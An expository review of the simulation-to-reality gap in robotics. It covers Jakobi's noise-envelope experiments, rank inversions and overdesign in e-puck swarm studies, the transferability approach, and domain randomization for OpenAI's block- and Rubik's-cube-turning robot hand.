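The second test used a robot at the University of Sussex that hung from a gantry and moved like a small wheeled robot with a camera on top. It had to drive towards a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square beside it. In 1994 Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved policies for this task on the robot itself, which took about 36 hours. These policies were about 80% reliable in the right light, but they failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps the researchers called the "disco lights".

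Jakobi wanted a policy that could do the task under the disco lights, but he did not try to model the lamps. In his simulator, a pixel that showed black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one that showed the triangle or square returned 14 or 15. Pixels that showed the floor or ceiling could return any value from 0 to 15. Depending on the trial, the values within these ranges stayed constant, changed over time, or changed as the robot turned. The only visual information a policy could rely on was that the shapes were brighter than the wall behind them.

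The rest of the simulator allowed for flaws in the robot, which had a warped, slightly misaligned mirror and loose drive belts. Jakobi shifted the simulated camera's view by up to eight degrees vertically and three degrees horizontally, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm, and varied the robot's momentum and wheel speeds.

The network he tested had evolved over nearly 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours of computing. It turned the robot on the spot until the triangle came into view and then steered the robot towards it, correcting course on the way. Under the disco lights, the robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures, it ran out of time. In another, Jakobi had blocked the light with his body while polishing the rails, and in the last, the robot drove into a wall for no clear reason.

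This was much better than the policies that had evolved on the robot, but Jakobi had changed more than the training environment. He first used the network design and evolutionary algorithm from 1994, then replaced them after repeated runs failed to produce a reliable policy. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the simulator. The earlier policies do show that training on a real robot has a similar problem to training in a simulator, because they had come to depend on the light in one laboratory, which was real but had nothing to do with the shapes.

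The third robot was about 30 cm long and had eight legs and sixteen motors. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi describes evolving a policy that made it walk, turn away from objects and back off when it bumped into something. A full simulator would have needed to predict what happened when legs collided or the robot's belly dragged along the floor. He left both out because neither happens when the robot walks properly.

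In his simulator, each leg added to the speed of its side of the robot, and legs nearer the ground counted for more. Suppose that two low legs push the robot forwards by 0.1 each, with a weight of 0.8, while two raised legs swing the other way by the same amount, with a weight of 0.2. The speed of that side is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12

In Jakobi's simulator, a raised leg could slow the robot down by swinging through the air, which can't happen in reality. This error still rewarded the right behaviour, because the simulated speed was highest when the legs moving the wrong way were as high as possible and the pushing legs were firmly on the ground. Jakobi also subtracted points for losing balance and for dragging the belly. The simulator was inaccurate for bad walking, but this did no harm as long as bad walking scored badly.

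Good policies evolved in almost every run, in about 14 hours. Jakobi wrote that they worked on the real robot, but he gave no measurements, because the legs had no position sensors and a printed paper could not include video. An early version of the program had a bug that applied the penalty for losing balance almost at random, but it still produced policies that made the robot walk well enough.

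The eight-legged robot is a weak test of the envelope-of-noise idea, because Jakobi decided that this simulator needed no random variation. He varied the simulator in the other two tests but did not compare it with a fixed version. The sets of 60 and 200 trials each measured one policy's reliability. They show that his method can produce a policy that works very well on a robot, but not how often it does so or how much of the success came from the variation.

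### What the designer has to know

Jakobi wrote that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable was finding them. Programmers can randomize a corridor's width because they know they had to choose one, but they can't deliberately randomize a bug they haven't noticed, like the collision error that threw Sims's jumpers into the air. Other random changes might happen to make such a bug harder to use, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

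Simulators usually added separate random noise to each sensor, as if the sensors' errors were unrelated. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two real light sensors an inch apart and recorded them for a minute at a time. Their readings had a correlation of 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a dim room.

This matters if a policy averages several sensors to reduce noise. When n sensors have equally strong noise and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the size of the noise by

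√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

Averaging six sensors with independent noise leaves 0.41 of a single sensor's noise. With a correlation of 0.85, it leaves 0.94, which is hardly an improvement. Correlation does help a policy that compares two sensors, because shared noise cancels out when the policy subtracts one reading from the other. A simulator with the wrong correlation can therefore be too easy for one policy and too hard for another, even if the noise on each sensor is the right size.

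Meeden tested whether more realistic noise improved transfer to a real robot. She evolved policies that kept a Khepera pointed at a light, ten times with independent noise and ten times with partly shared noise, which is more realistic. Both groups did much worse on the robot than in the simulator. The shared-noise group's performance dropped less, but the difference was small enough to be chance. After further evolution on the robot, the shared-noise group scored 0.795 out of 1 and the other group 0.763, a statistically significant difference. This was with 5% noise. With 10% noise, the two groups performed about equally well.

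The designer also has to choose a base set that is large enough for the task. Leaving out too much is usually easy to notice, because no good policy evolves. Jakobi and Meeden both pointed out a less visible problem, which is that evolution can't discover a useful feature of the world if the designer left it out. For the eight-legged robot, Jakobi needed to know what successful walking looked like before he could decide what to ignore. He admitted that this approach might be useless for many robots and tasks, because the physics of successful behavior may not be obvious beforehand or any simpler than the physics of failure.

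Jakobi describes another objection, which Mataric and Cliff raised in *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots* (1996). They accepted that carefully tested simulators could produce working policies, but expected that as robots and their tasks became more complicated, the simulators would too, until they ran too slowly to save any time or took more time to design than they saved.

Jakobi replied that the work involved depends on the base set, and that a complicated task can have a simple one. He gave the example of a maze with many junctions, where a series of lights showed the robot every turn it would have to make. Remembering the whole route would be much harder than remembering one turn, but the simulator would need only the same corridor model. He cited the gantry robot as evidence that the method could handle vision, and an earlier version of the eight-legged robot as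 evidence that it could handle many motors. He did not run the larger maze, and he said it was too early to know whether future robots would need complicated interactions with their surroundings.

Jakobi's approach works best for tasks in which the robot can avoid the difficult physics. A robot in a corridor succeeds by not touching the walls, so its simulator doesn't need a good model of collisions. A robot that pushes a cube or turns an object in its hand has to touch things, so contact belongs to the base set, and the designer has to model it well enough for random variation to cover the remaining errors.

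Researchers kept looking for other ways to cross the reality gap, and Stanton's *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics* lists several. These include adjusting the simulator after trials on the robot, alternating between simulated and real trials, and learning to predict which behaviours the simulator gets right. Stanton calls the gap an important area of research and cites a 2017 paper by Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis whose title begins *20 years of reality gap*. Domain randomization, a later method similar to Jakobi's, trains a policy across many randomly varied simulators.

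Stanton also tested a form of noise that does not require the designer to decide which parts of the simulator to vary. He evolved neural networks that made a simulated four-legged robot climb over a wall. Each time the program built a network, it made small random changes to its connection strengths. This favoured networks that still worked despite the changes.

He then tested the networks in a simulator where ground friction varied from trial to trial, which it had never done during evolution. Networks that had evolved without the random changes did worse than they had with constant friction, while those that had evolved with the changes showed no significant loss. A randomly chosen result from the networks evolved with random changes would be better than one from the other group about 76% of the time. Stanton used the varying friction as a stand-in for a real robot, which he did not test.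 He suggested that his method could replace Jakobi's variation of the base set, but did not show that it would stop a policy from depending on implementation aspects.

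## Robot swarms that improved in simulation and got worse in reality

Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles has used robot swarms to study whether the better of two policies in simulation is also better in reality, which Jakobi's maze and gantry tests could not show. A swarm is a group of simple robots without a leader. Every robot runs the same policy and reacts only to what it senses nearby, but the score depends on what the whole group achieves.

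Writing such a policy by hand is hard, because the designer has to work backwards from the group's behaviour to each robot's. Birattari's group uses automatic design methods instead. Each method consists of an optimizer and a class of policies for it to search. The optimizer tests policies in a simulator and returns the best one it finds.

### Two design methods that changed places

These experiments use the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across. It can sense obstacles, light and the shade of the floor, and detect other e-pucks up to about 70 cm away. The group simulates it in ARGoS, a program made for robot swarms.

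*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared two design methods. EvoStick evolves 50 numbers in a small neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Vanilla builds a policy from parts that people wrote in advance without a particular task in mind: six behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. A Vanilla policy can have at most four states, each running one behaviour, so the method has far fewer policies to choose from than EvoStick.

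In the aggregation task, the robots had to gather on one of two black patches. In the foraging task, they had to travel back and forth between food patches and a nest. The researchers gave two design methods, EvoStick and Vanilla, 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 simulation runs to design a policy, and then ran the policies on 20 e-puck robots. EvoStick did better than Vanilla in simulation, but Vanilla did better on the robots. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, call this a *rank inversion*.

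A reality gap does not by itself change the order of two policies. If a simulator added the same amount to every score, it would still pick the right winner. Policy 1 leads in simulation but loses in reality when

0 < V(π₁; M̂, R) − V(π₂; M̂, R) < gap(π₁) − gap(π₂)

Suppose one swarm collects 60 items in simulation and another collects 50. If their gaps between simulation and reality are 45 and 15 items, the first will collect 15 items in reality and the second 35. The ranking reverses because the first swarm's gap is larger by 30 items, which is more than its 10-item lead in simulation.

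Vanilla and EvoStick also used different optimizers, which might have explained the result. To check this, Francesca and colleagues built a third method, FnnStick, which combined EvoStick's neural network with Vanilla's optimizer. If the optimizer explained Vanilla's success, FnnStick should have beaten EvoStick on the robots. Instead, it did about as well in aggregation and worse in foraging. The likely reason is therefore the kind of policy, though the check used only ten policies from each method.

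### Longer searches and worse robots

Birattari's group thinks that EvoStick overfits the simulator. Overfitting is a familiar problem in machine learning. A program that learns to predict house prices from a hundred past sales first picks up general patterns, such as larger houses costing more. If training goes on too long, it also picks up coincidences in those hundred sales. Its error on the old sales keeps falling, but its error on new sales starts to rise.

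In this comparison, the simulator corresponds to the old sales and the real arena to the new sales. If the comparison holds, a design method that runs for too long should produce policies that keep improving in simulation while getting worse in reality. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, named this effect *overdesign* and set out to observe it.

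They used EvoStick and the aggregation task, with 20 e-pucks in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 m². After 240 seconds, an overhead tracking system counted the robots on each patch. The score was

F = max(Nₐ, N_b)/20

where Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of robots on the two patches. With 12 robots on one patch and 5 on the other, the score would be 0.6.

The researchers ran EvoStick 30 times, for 256 rounds of evolution each. In each round, they simulated 100 networks ten times each, or 1,000 simulations in all. They saved the best network from every run after rounds 4, 16, 64 and 256, which gave them 120 networks. They then ran each saved network once in the simulator and once on the robots.

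Between rounds 64 and 256, which took another 192,000 simulations per run, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots. Both changes were statistically significant, though the paper plots the averages without giving the numbers. The gap between the simulated and real scores must therefore have grown by more than the simulated score did, so it accounts for all of the apparent improvement.

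Someone who watched only the simulated scores would have kept the networks from round 256. Birattari and colleagues suggest stopping the search early, as people do when they train neural networks on data. But it is hard to know when to stop. It took 120 robot runs to see that round 64 was better than round 256, and the best stopping point could lie anywhere between the rounds they sampled. They call their results preliminary, because they tested one design method on one task.

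### Why a less flexible method might transfer better

Overfitting also depends on how flexible the learning program is. For predictions with a squared error, statisticians split the expected error into parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the average error that remains because the program cannot represent the true pattern. Variance is how much its predictions change with the particular examples it learned from. Noise is variation that no program can predict. A flexible program usually has low bias and high variance because it can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones in its examples.

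Francesca and colleagues designed Vanilla with this trade-off in mind. EvoStick can produce many ways of moving that Vanilla cannot, and some will score well only because of quirks in the simulator. Vanilla's ready-made behaviours rule out most of these, but also some good policies, which could explain why Vanilla did worse in simulation.

The rank inversion fits this account but does not show that flexibility caused it. People wrote Vanilla's behaviours for the e-puck, so Vanilla may also have done well because those behaviours were sensible.

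### Nine methods and a random walk

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison of EvoStick and eight more advanced methods for evolving neural networks. The baselines were Chocolate, which is Vanilla with a better optimizer, and a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns by a random amount and drives on.

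Two of the five tasks were slightly different forms of the earlier aggregation and foraging tasks. In the other three, the robots had to gather at a home area, crowd into a shelter or pass through a gate in the right direction. Each design method produced ten policies per task, using 200,000 simulation runs for each policy, and the researchers ran the policies on 20 e-pucks. All the methods used simulator noise and random starting conditions in training, two of the usual precautions since Jakobi.

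| Policies | In simulation | On the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nine neural-network methods | About as good as Chocolate, sometimes better | Much worse than in simulation |
| Chocolate | Good | Somewhat worse than in simulation, but better than all nine |
| Random walk | Worse than all the others | About the same, and only slightly worse than the nine |

The few differences among the nine neural-network methods in simulation disappeared on the robots rather than reversing, so the simulated comparison did not help in choosing among them. The advanced methods had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in simulation or on the robots.

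These results support the overfitting account only in part. Two of the methods used networks with an extra layer and about 350 adjustable numbers instead of 50. If flexibility were the main problem, these networks should have transferred worse than the small ones, but Hasselmann and colleagues found that all nine methods performed similarly. However, all nine performed close to the level of a random walk, so the larger networks had little room to do worse.

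Hasselmann and colleagues also found that the simulator did not model friction well enough, so robots that slid along walls and past each other in simulation got stuck in reality. Real e-pucks also differ slightly from one another in their motors and sensors. The robots moved in orderly circles in simulation, but some of the circles were squashed and irregular on the real floor.

Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the simulator was still reasonably faithful, since the random walk looked almost the same in simulation and in reality. But a robot on a random walk turns away when it meets a wall or another robot, so its movement rarely depends on friction with them. The close match shows that the simulator was accurate for that behaviour, but it is little evidence of accuracy for policies that bring many robots together in a small space, where the differences were largest.

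### A second simulator in the place of reality

Ligot and Birattari questioned the common explanation that the reality gap exists because simulators are too simple, first in a 2018 paper and again in a longer study, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*. They designed policies in one simulator and tested them in another, which they called a *pseudo-reality*. If policies lost performance only because reality is more complex than a simulator, they should lose none when moved between two equally complex simulators.

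Both of their models were versions of ARGoS and differed only in how much noise they added. The table gives the settings. Light readings run from 0 to 1, so a random error of up to 0.90 in either direction almost completely obscures them.

| Part of the robot | What the setting controls | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Typical size of random speed errors | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Obstacle sensors | Largest random error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
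| Light sensors | Largest random error | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Floor sensors | Largest random error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Detection of other robots | Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Policies designed in simulator A performed worse in simulator B, and EvoStick and Vanilla swapped ranks, as they had on the real robots. This test used no robots, and B included no physical effect that was missing from A.

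Ligot and Birattari had found B by trial and error while looking for a model that would reproduce the earlier robot results, so one could object that they had picked a model to suit their argument. In a second experiment, they therefore drew many models at random from a range of noise settings around A, and got similar results.

In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) used real robots to test whether B, which predicts the real drop so well, is also more realistic and better for designing policies. They used EvoStick and Chocolate to design policies in each model for aggregation and foraging, ten for each combination of method, model and task, and ran all 80 on swarms of 20 e-pucks. The table shows how much of the simulated score the policies lost on average, with 95% confidence intervals.

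| Method | Designed in A | Designed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% (20–38%) | 25% (13–37%) |
| EvoStick | 81% (74–88%) | 86% (80–92%) |

The average loss depended heavily on the design method and hardly at all on the simulator. If two policies lost these average amounts in model A, the EvoStick policy would need nearly four times the simulated score of the Chocolate policy to perform equally well on the robots.

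These experiments show that the gap can appear even when the simulator is no simpler than its target, as long as the two differ in something the policy has come to depend on. Accuracy may still matter. Models A and B shared the same physics, including the poorly modeled friction that Hasselmann and colleagues noticed, so a simulator that modeled friction better might have reduced EvoStick's losses. But a strong search could still produce a policy that depends on whatever errors remained.

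A pseudo-reality could also serve as a cheap test. In the same 2022 paper, Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 policies from seven earlier studies, all designed in model A and already tested on real e-pucks. They then compared three ways of predicting the real scores: running each policy in A again, running it in B, and running it in one randomly chosen model. They measured the error of a prediction as

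((predicted score − real score)/real score)²

The median error was 1.0 for model A, so a typical prediction was wrong by as much as the real score. It was 0.26 for model B, or about half the real score, and 0.41 for a random model. The improvement came mainly from evolved neural networks, for which the median error in model A was almost 26, which would mean predicting about six times the real score. Model A was already about as good as the others for policies written by people and policies from methods like Chocolate.

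The second simulator was much less useful for choosing between two policies. Across 43,520 pairs, model A identified the better one 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. Model B was right 54% of the time and a random model 51%. When the two policies came from different families, such as a neural network and a Chocolate policy, B was right in 67% of cases, but only in 46% when they came from the same family. A pseudo-reality can therefore show that a whole kind of policy is fragile, but it cannot yet replace the robots for choosing between two similar policies.

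### Searching for behaviours that transfer

In 2013, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead accepted that the simulator was wrong in places and used a few trials on the robot to learn where. Their *transferability approach* is the kind of search that produced the successful quadruped gait described at the start.

The method needs a number for how differently a policy behaves in the two environments, called the simulation-to-reality disparity. In the simplest version, this is the size of the reality gap:

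D(π) = |gap(π)|

It can also compare behaviours, such as the paths a robot takes, because two very different paths may earn the same score.

Measuring D takes a trial on the robot, so the optimizer cannot do it for every candidate. Instead, it uses a *surrogate model*, a quick formula that estimates D from the policy's behaviour in simulation. The model assumes that policies that behave alike in simulation will also transfer about equally well. One simple formula takes the disparities measured so far and averages them, giving more weight to the policies most similar to the new one:

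D̂(π) = Σ wᵢD(πᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢ²

Here πᵢ is a policy that has already run on the robot, and dᵢ measures how much its simulated behaviour differs from that of the new policy π. Suppose the robot has tried two gaits, with disparities of 0.9 m and 0.1 m. A new gait differs from the first by 1 unit and from the second by 3, so the weights are 1 and 1/9. The estimated disparity is (0.9 + 0.1/9)/(1 + 1/9), or 0.82 m. It is high because the new gait is more similar to the one that transferred badly.

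The evolutionary algorithm then looks for policies with a high simulated score and a low estimated disparity. It discards a policy only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a gait that covers 1.0 m with an estimated disparity of 0.3 m is discarded if another covers 1.2 m with 0.1 m, but a gait that covers 1.3 m with 0.9 m is kept because no other gait goes as far. Not combining the measures into one score avoids having to decide in advance how much disparity to accept for an extra metre of distance. From time to time the method runs another policy on the robot, measures its disparity and updates the surrogate model.

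Koos and colleagues tried this on a single e-puck that had to navigate an arena and on a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find policies that scored well and transferred. In simulation, the four-legged robot's transferable gait covered 0.10 m less than the average best gait from searches that optimized only for distance, but on the physical robot it covered 0.68 m more.

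Ten trials are far too few to map a robot's whole range of behaviour, but they can be enough for the surrogate model to steer the search away from regions that transfer badly. This works if those regions are large and the behaviours within them fail in similar ways. If tiny changes in a policy determined whether it transferred, a few trials would reveal little about other policies.

The trials are also a problem for swarms, because each one takes 20 robots. Hasselmann and colleagues point out that a method with robot trials no longer designs policies in simulation alone, as the Brussels group aims to do. They knew of no one who had tried such a method on a swarm. Ligot and Birattari suggest that a pseudo-reality could replace some of the trials.

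The transferability approach chooses among behaviours but does not correct the simulator. It could find a good gait for the quadruped because some gaits that scored well in simulation also worked on the floor. If every high-scoring gait had failed on the floor, the search would have returned fast gaits with large disparities and slow ones with small disparities, down to a robot that stands still. It would also have missed any gait that walks well on the floor but badly in simulation, because its scores come from the simulator. To find a good gait in that situation, the researchers would have to improve the simulator or let the robot learn on the floor.

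## A robot hand trained in randomized simulators

The transferability approach needs trials on the robot to find out where the simulator is wrong. Domain randomization is meant to work without them. Like Jakobi's method, it varies the simulator between simulated trials, but it uses large neural networks and far more computing.

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the settings that the program varies, such as friction, mass or lighting, and M̂(ξ) for the simulator with those settings. The designer chooses how likely each ξ is, and the optimizer looks for the policy that maximizes

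J(π) = E_ξ[ V(π; M̂(ξ), R) ]

J is the average of V over the simulators. In practice, the program draws a new ξ at the start of each rollout and uses the resulting rewards to update the policy.

### From pictures to physics

The method first became popular for images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures. They gave everything in the pictures random, unnatural textures instead of realistic ones, on the theory that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid them, and a robot used it to pick things up in a cluttered scene.

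In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator drew 95 settings at random, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most stayed fixed during a rollout, but the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. One reason they gave for the method was that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning are prone to exploiting the simulator. Their policy pushed the real puck about as well as the simulated one, without further training.

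### Turning a block

Peng, Tobin and several of their co-authors worked at the AI company OpenAI, which next applied the method to a robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. Its 20 motors move the joints by pulling on tendons. The hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the program set a new target. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long.

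Unlike Jakobi's robots, the hand had to rely on the physics of contact, which its MuJoCo-based simulator modeled crudely. The simulator treated the fingers as rigid and drove the joints directly, without tendons.

The researchers varied four groups of things:

- **Physical settings.** The block's size changed by up to 5%, friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%. The damping of the joints ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its normal value.
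- **Effects missing from the engine.** These included slack in the tendons, a delay of about 80 milliseconds on roughly half the motors, tracking markers that disappeared for a second, and small random pushes on the block.
- **Noise in the observations.** Part of it stayed the same for a whole rollout, and part changed at every step.
- **Appearance.** Colours, lighting and camera positions varied for a separate network that estimated the block's position from three cameras.

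The researchers also left out the hand's own touch sensors, whose readings depended on air pressure and temperature, among other things, and would have been hard to simulate.

To find out which variations mattered, the researchers trained five policies, four of them with some or all of the variation removed, and ran each ten times on the hand. They alternated between policies so that wear on the hand would affect them all about equally. The table shows how many targets each policy reached in a row when motion tracking, instead of cameras, located the block.

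| Training simulator | Mean | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No variation in physical settings | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| No variations at all | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Each row covers only one policy, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to come from a few lucky trials. A considerable reality gap remained even with all the variations, since the best-trained policy averaged 43.4 successes in simulation. Observation noise mattered more when the hand relied on cameras, which are less precise than motion tracking. Training without this noise reduced the camera-based median from 11.5 to 3.5.

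### How the policy adapts during a trial

The block policy was a recurrent neural network, which has a kind of memory because it carries a set of stored numbers from one step to the next. At the start of a trial, these numbers contain no information about the block. The policy then moves the fingers and receives observations of how the block responds. A large block responds differently from a small one, so the stored numbers come to depend on the block's size. They then affect the policy's next actions, although the connections in the network do not change.

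After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the numbers stored in the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, a policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory, although the trials took place at different times. In a simulator without variation, policies with and without memory did equally well. Memory is useful when the policy has to infer which version of the physics applies.

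In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly by having a policy repeatedly turn a whole Rubik's cube over in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The first turn took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds each. When the researchers erased the stored numbers after the tenth turn, the policy slowed down and then sped up again. It did the same when they suddenly changed the physics, but in that case it also failed more often at first.

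These experiments are good evidence that the policy adapts in simulation, but the evidence from the physical hand is weaker. The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy could have gathered much information, but the researchers did not count how often this happened.

### Letting the program choose the ranges

The researchers spent months manually tuning the ranges for the block, repeatedly changing the simulator and trying the policy on the robot hand. The policy trained only in simulation, but the researchers designed that simulation using what they had learned from real trials.

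The result was also fragile. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the old block policy again a year later, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, probably because the team had since modified the hand and the rest of the set-up. They therefore developed *automatic domain randomization*, or ADR, which adjusts the ranges during training:

1. Every physical setting starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
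2. In about half of the rollouts, the program picks one setting and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws the other settings at random and counts the policy's successes.
3. After 240 such results for the same end, the program takes their average. If the average is at least 20 successes, it moves that end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, it moves the end inwards.

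For example, the program set the width of the Rubik's cube to

5.7 cm × e^(0.15λ)

and changed the limits of λ by 0.02 at a time. The first step outwards raises the upper limit from 5.7 cm by about 0.17 mm. By the end of training, the width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, which takes about 50 steps in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

The policy therefore starts with one easy simulator and gets harder ones as it improves. Policies that started with wide, fixed ranges learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took.

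The researchers measured the overall amount of variation by the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges:

H = (1/d) Σ ln(uᵢ − lᵢ)

Here d is the number of settings, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of setting i. For the cube, H was 0.479 for the best policy and at most −0.569 for one trained with hand-chosen ranges. The difference is at least 1.048, so the automatic ranges were typically at least e^1.048, or 2.9, times as wide as the hand-chosen ones.

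The fairest test of ADR used the block. It compared two policies trained for the same time with the same computing power, one with manually chosen ranges and one with ADR. In a simulated test, the policy trained on manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the ADR policy averaged 40.5. On the physical hand, the manual-range policy averaged 2.7 and the ADR policy 13.3, a rank inversion like those in the swarm experiments. The simulated test used the manually chosen ranges, so it favoured the policy that had trained on them. An ADR policy trained for much longer averaged 32.0 successes on the physical hand, with a median of 42.

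### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to handle than a block because its faces turn and can jam. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom, and the researchers only roughly matched its physics to a real cube's. They trained the policy for several months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

An existing program computed the sequence of moves that would solve the puzzle, and the policy only carried them out, one at a time. Each move was either a flip, which brought a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face.

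Each trial started with a solved cube, and the hand had to scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. This is as hard as solving the cube from the scrambled position, and it saved the researchers from scrambling the cube correctly themselves before every trial. No position of a Rubik's cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and almost all need fewer. The table shows the results of ten trials per policy. "Half" means at least 22 of the 43 moves.

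| Ranges and training | Source of the face angles | Mean number of moves | Half | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

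The best policy completed the full sequence in two of ten trials and failed one move before the end in a third. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Completing a long sequence also requires very reliable moves. If every move succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all 43 is p⁴³, so a 20% success rate implies that p is about 96%. To complete the sequence nine times out of ten, the hand would need to succeed at about 99.8% of its moves.

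How much this proves is open to dispute. Ordinary software worked out the solution, though the word "solving" in the paper's title could suggest that the robot did. Akkaya and colleagues say plainly that their problem was sensing and control, but even there the hand usually failed on the longest sequences. The two complete runs relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand never finished, even though the researchers had cut a corner from each centre sticker to make the angles visible.

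In the researchers' favour, they used a general-purpose hand, whereas the other cube-solving robots they knew of could only solve cubes. They tested it on a randomly drawn sequence of moves, as long as the hardest cube would require. The hand also kept working when they put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though its training had included none of these. They did not measure how much these disturbances reduced its success.

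It is unclear how much of the success came from randomization. In the comparable pair of policies, which both trained for two weeks, ADR only raised the average from 1.8 moves to 3.8. The much better policies had wider randomization ranges, but they had also trained for months with more computing power, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed. A more accurate simulator also helped. On a simplified cube, a better model of the hand's joints and tendons raised the average from 4.8 face turns to 14.3. The cube experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn difficult contact tasks in an imperfect simulator, but not that randomization makes accuracy unnecessary.

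The evidence is clearer for the network that located the cube from camera images. Without randomization, its error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. On real images, it did no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 126 degrees on average. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

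### An exploit that randomization leaves in place

An invented example shows what randomization can and cannot remove. Suppose a simulated hand can use five friction values, and the real friction is close but not equal to the middle one. Policy A relies on an exact amount of slip, so it scores 10 at the middle value and 0 at the others. Policy B holds the block more firmly and scores 7 at all five values and on the real hand.

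In a simulator fixed at the middle value, A beats B by 10 to 7. If the simulator draws all five values equally often, A averages only 2 (10/5), and B wins.

Another policy, C, exploits an error in the simulator's contact code. When a finger squeezes a corner of the block, the simulator spins the block into the target position. C scores 10 in all five versions of the simulator because they share this code, but it scores 0 on the real hand.

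| Policy | Fixed simulator | Randomized simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

C wins in the randomized simulator and fails in reality. The definition of the reality gap explains why. Averaged over the versions, a policy's simulated score is

J(π) = V(π; M, R) + E_ξ[gap(π, ξ)]

where gap(π, ξ) is the gap between version ξ and reality. Randomization reduces A's average gap from 10 to 2 but leaves C's at 10. With a hundred friction values, A would average 0.1 and C would still average 10. Randomization removes only those exploits that depend on something the designer varies.

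Akkaya and colleagues acknowledged a closely related limit: ADR cannot vary an effect that the simulator does not model. Their partial remedy was to disturb the policy in ways that nobody had designed. At the start of each rollout, the program created a small neural network with random connections and mixed its output into the commands to the hand:

a = (1 − α)a_policy + αa_random

ADR adjusted the strength of the disturbance through α, a number between 0 and 1. The random network also pushed and twisted the pieces of the cube. Such disturbances would probably spoil an exploit that needed precise movements, but C would still work if squeezing anywhere near the corner were enough.

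A smaller problem was that an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand that was missing from the simulated one. Another was that the real hand managed only a few turns in a row with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that this might be because they had not varied MuJoCo's settings for rolling.

### What randomization costs

The most obvious drawback of randomization is that training takes more computation. A policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block in a fixed simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well in the fully randomized one. On OpenAI's computers, this increased training time from an hour and a half to 50 hours. Da and colleagues warn that varying too many things too strongly can also make training unstable, and they describe gradual methods such as ADR as a way to avoid this.

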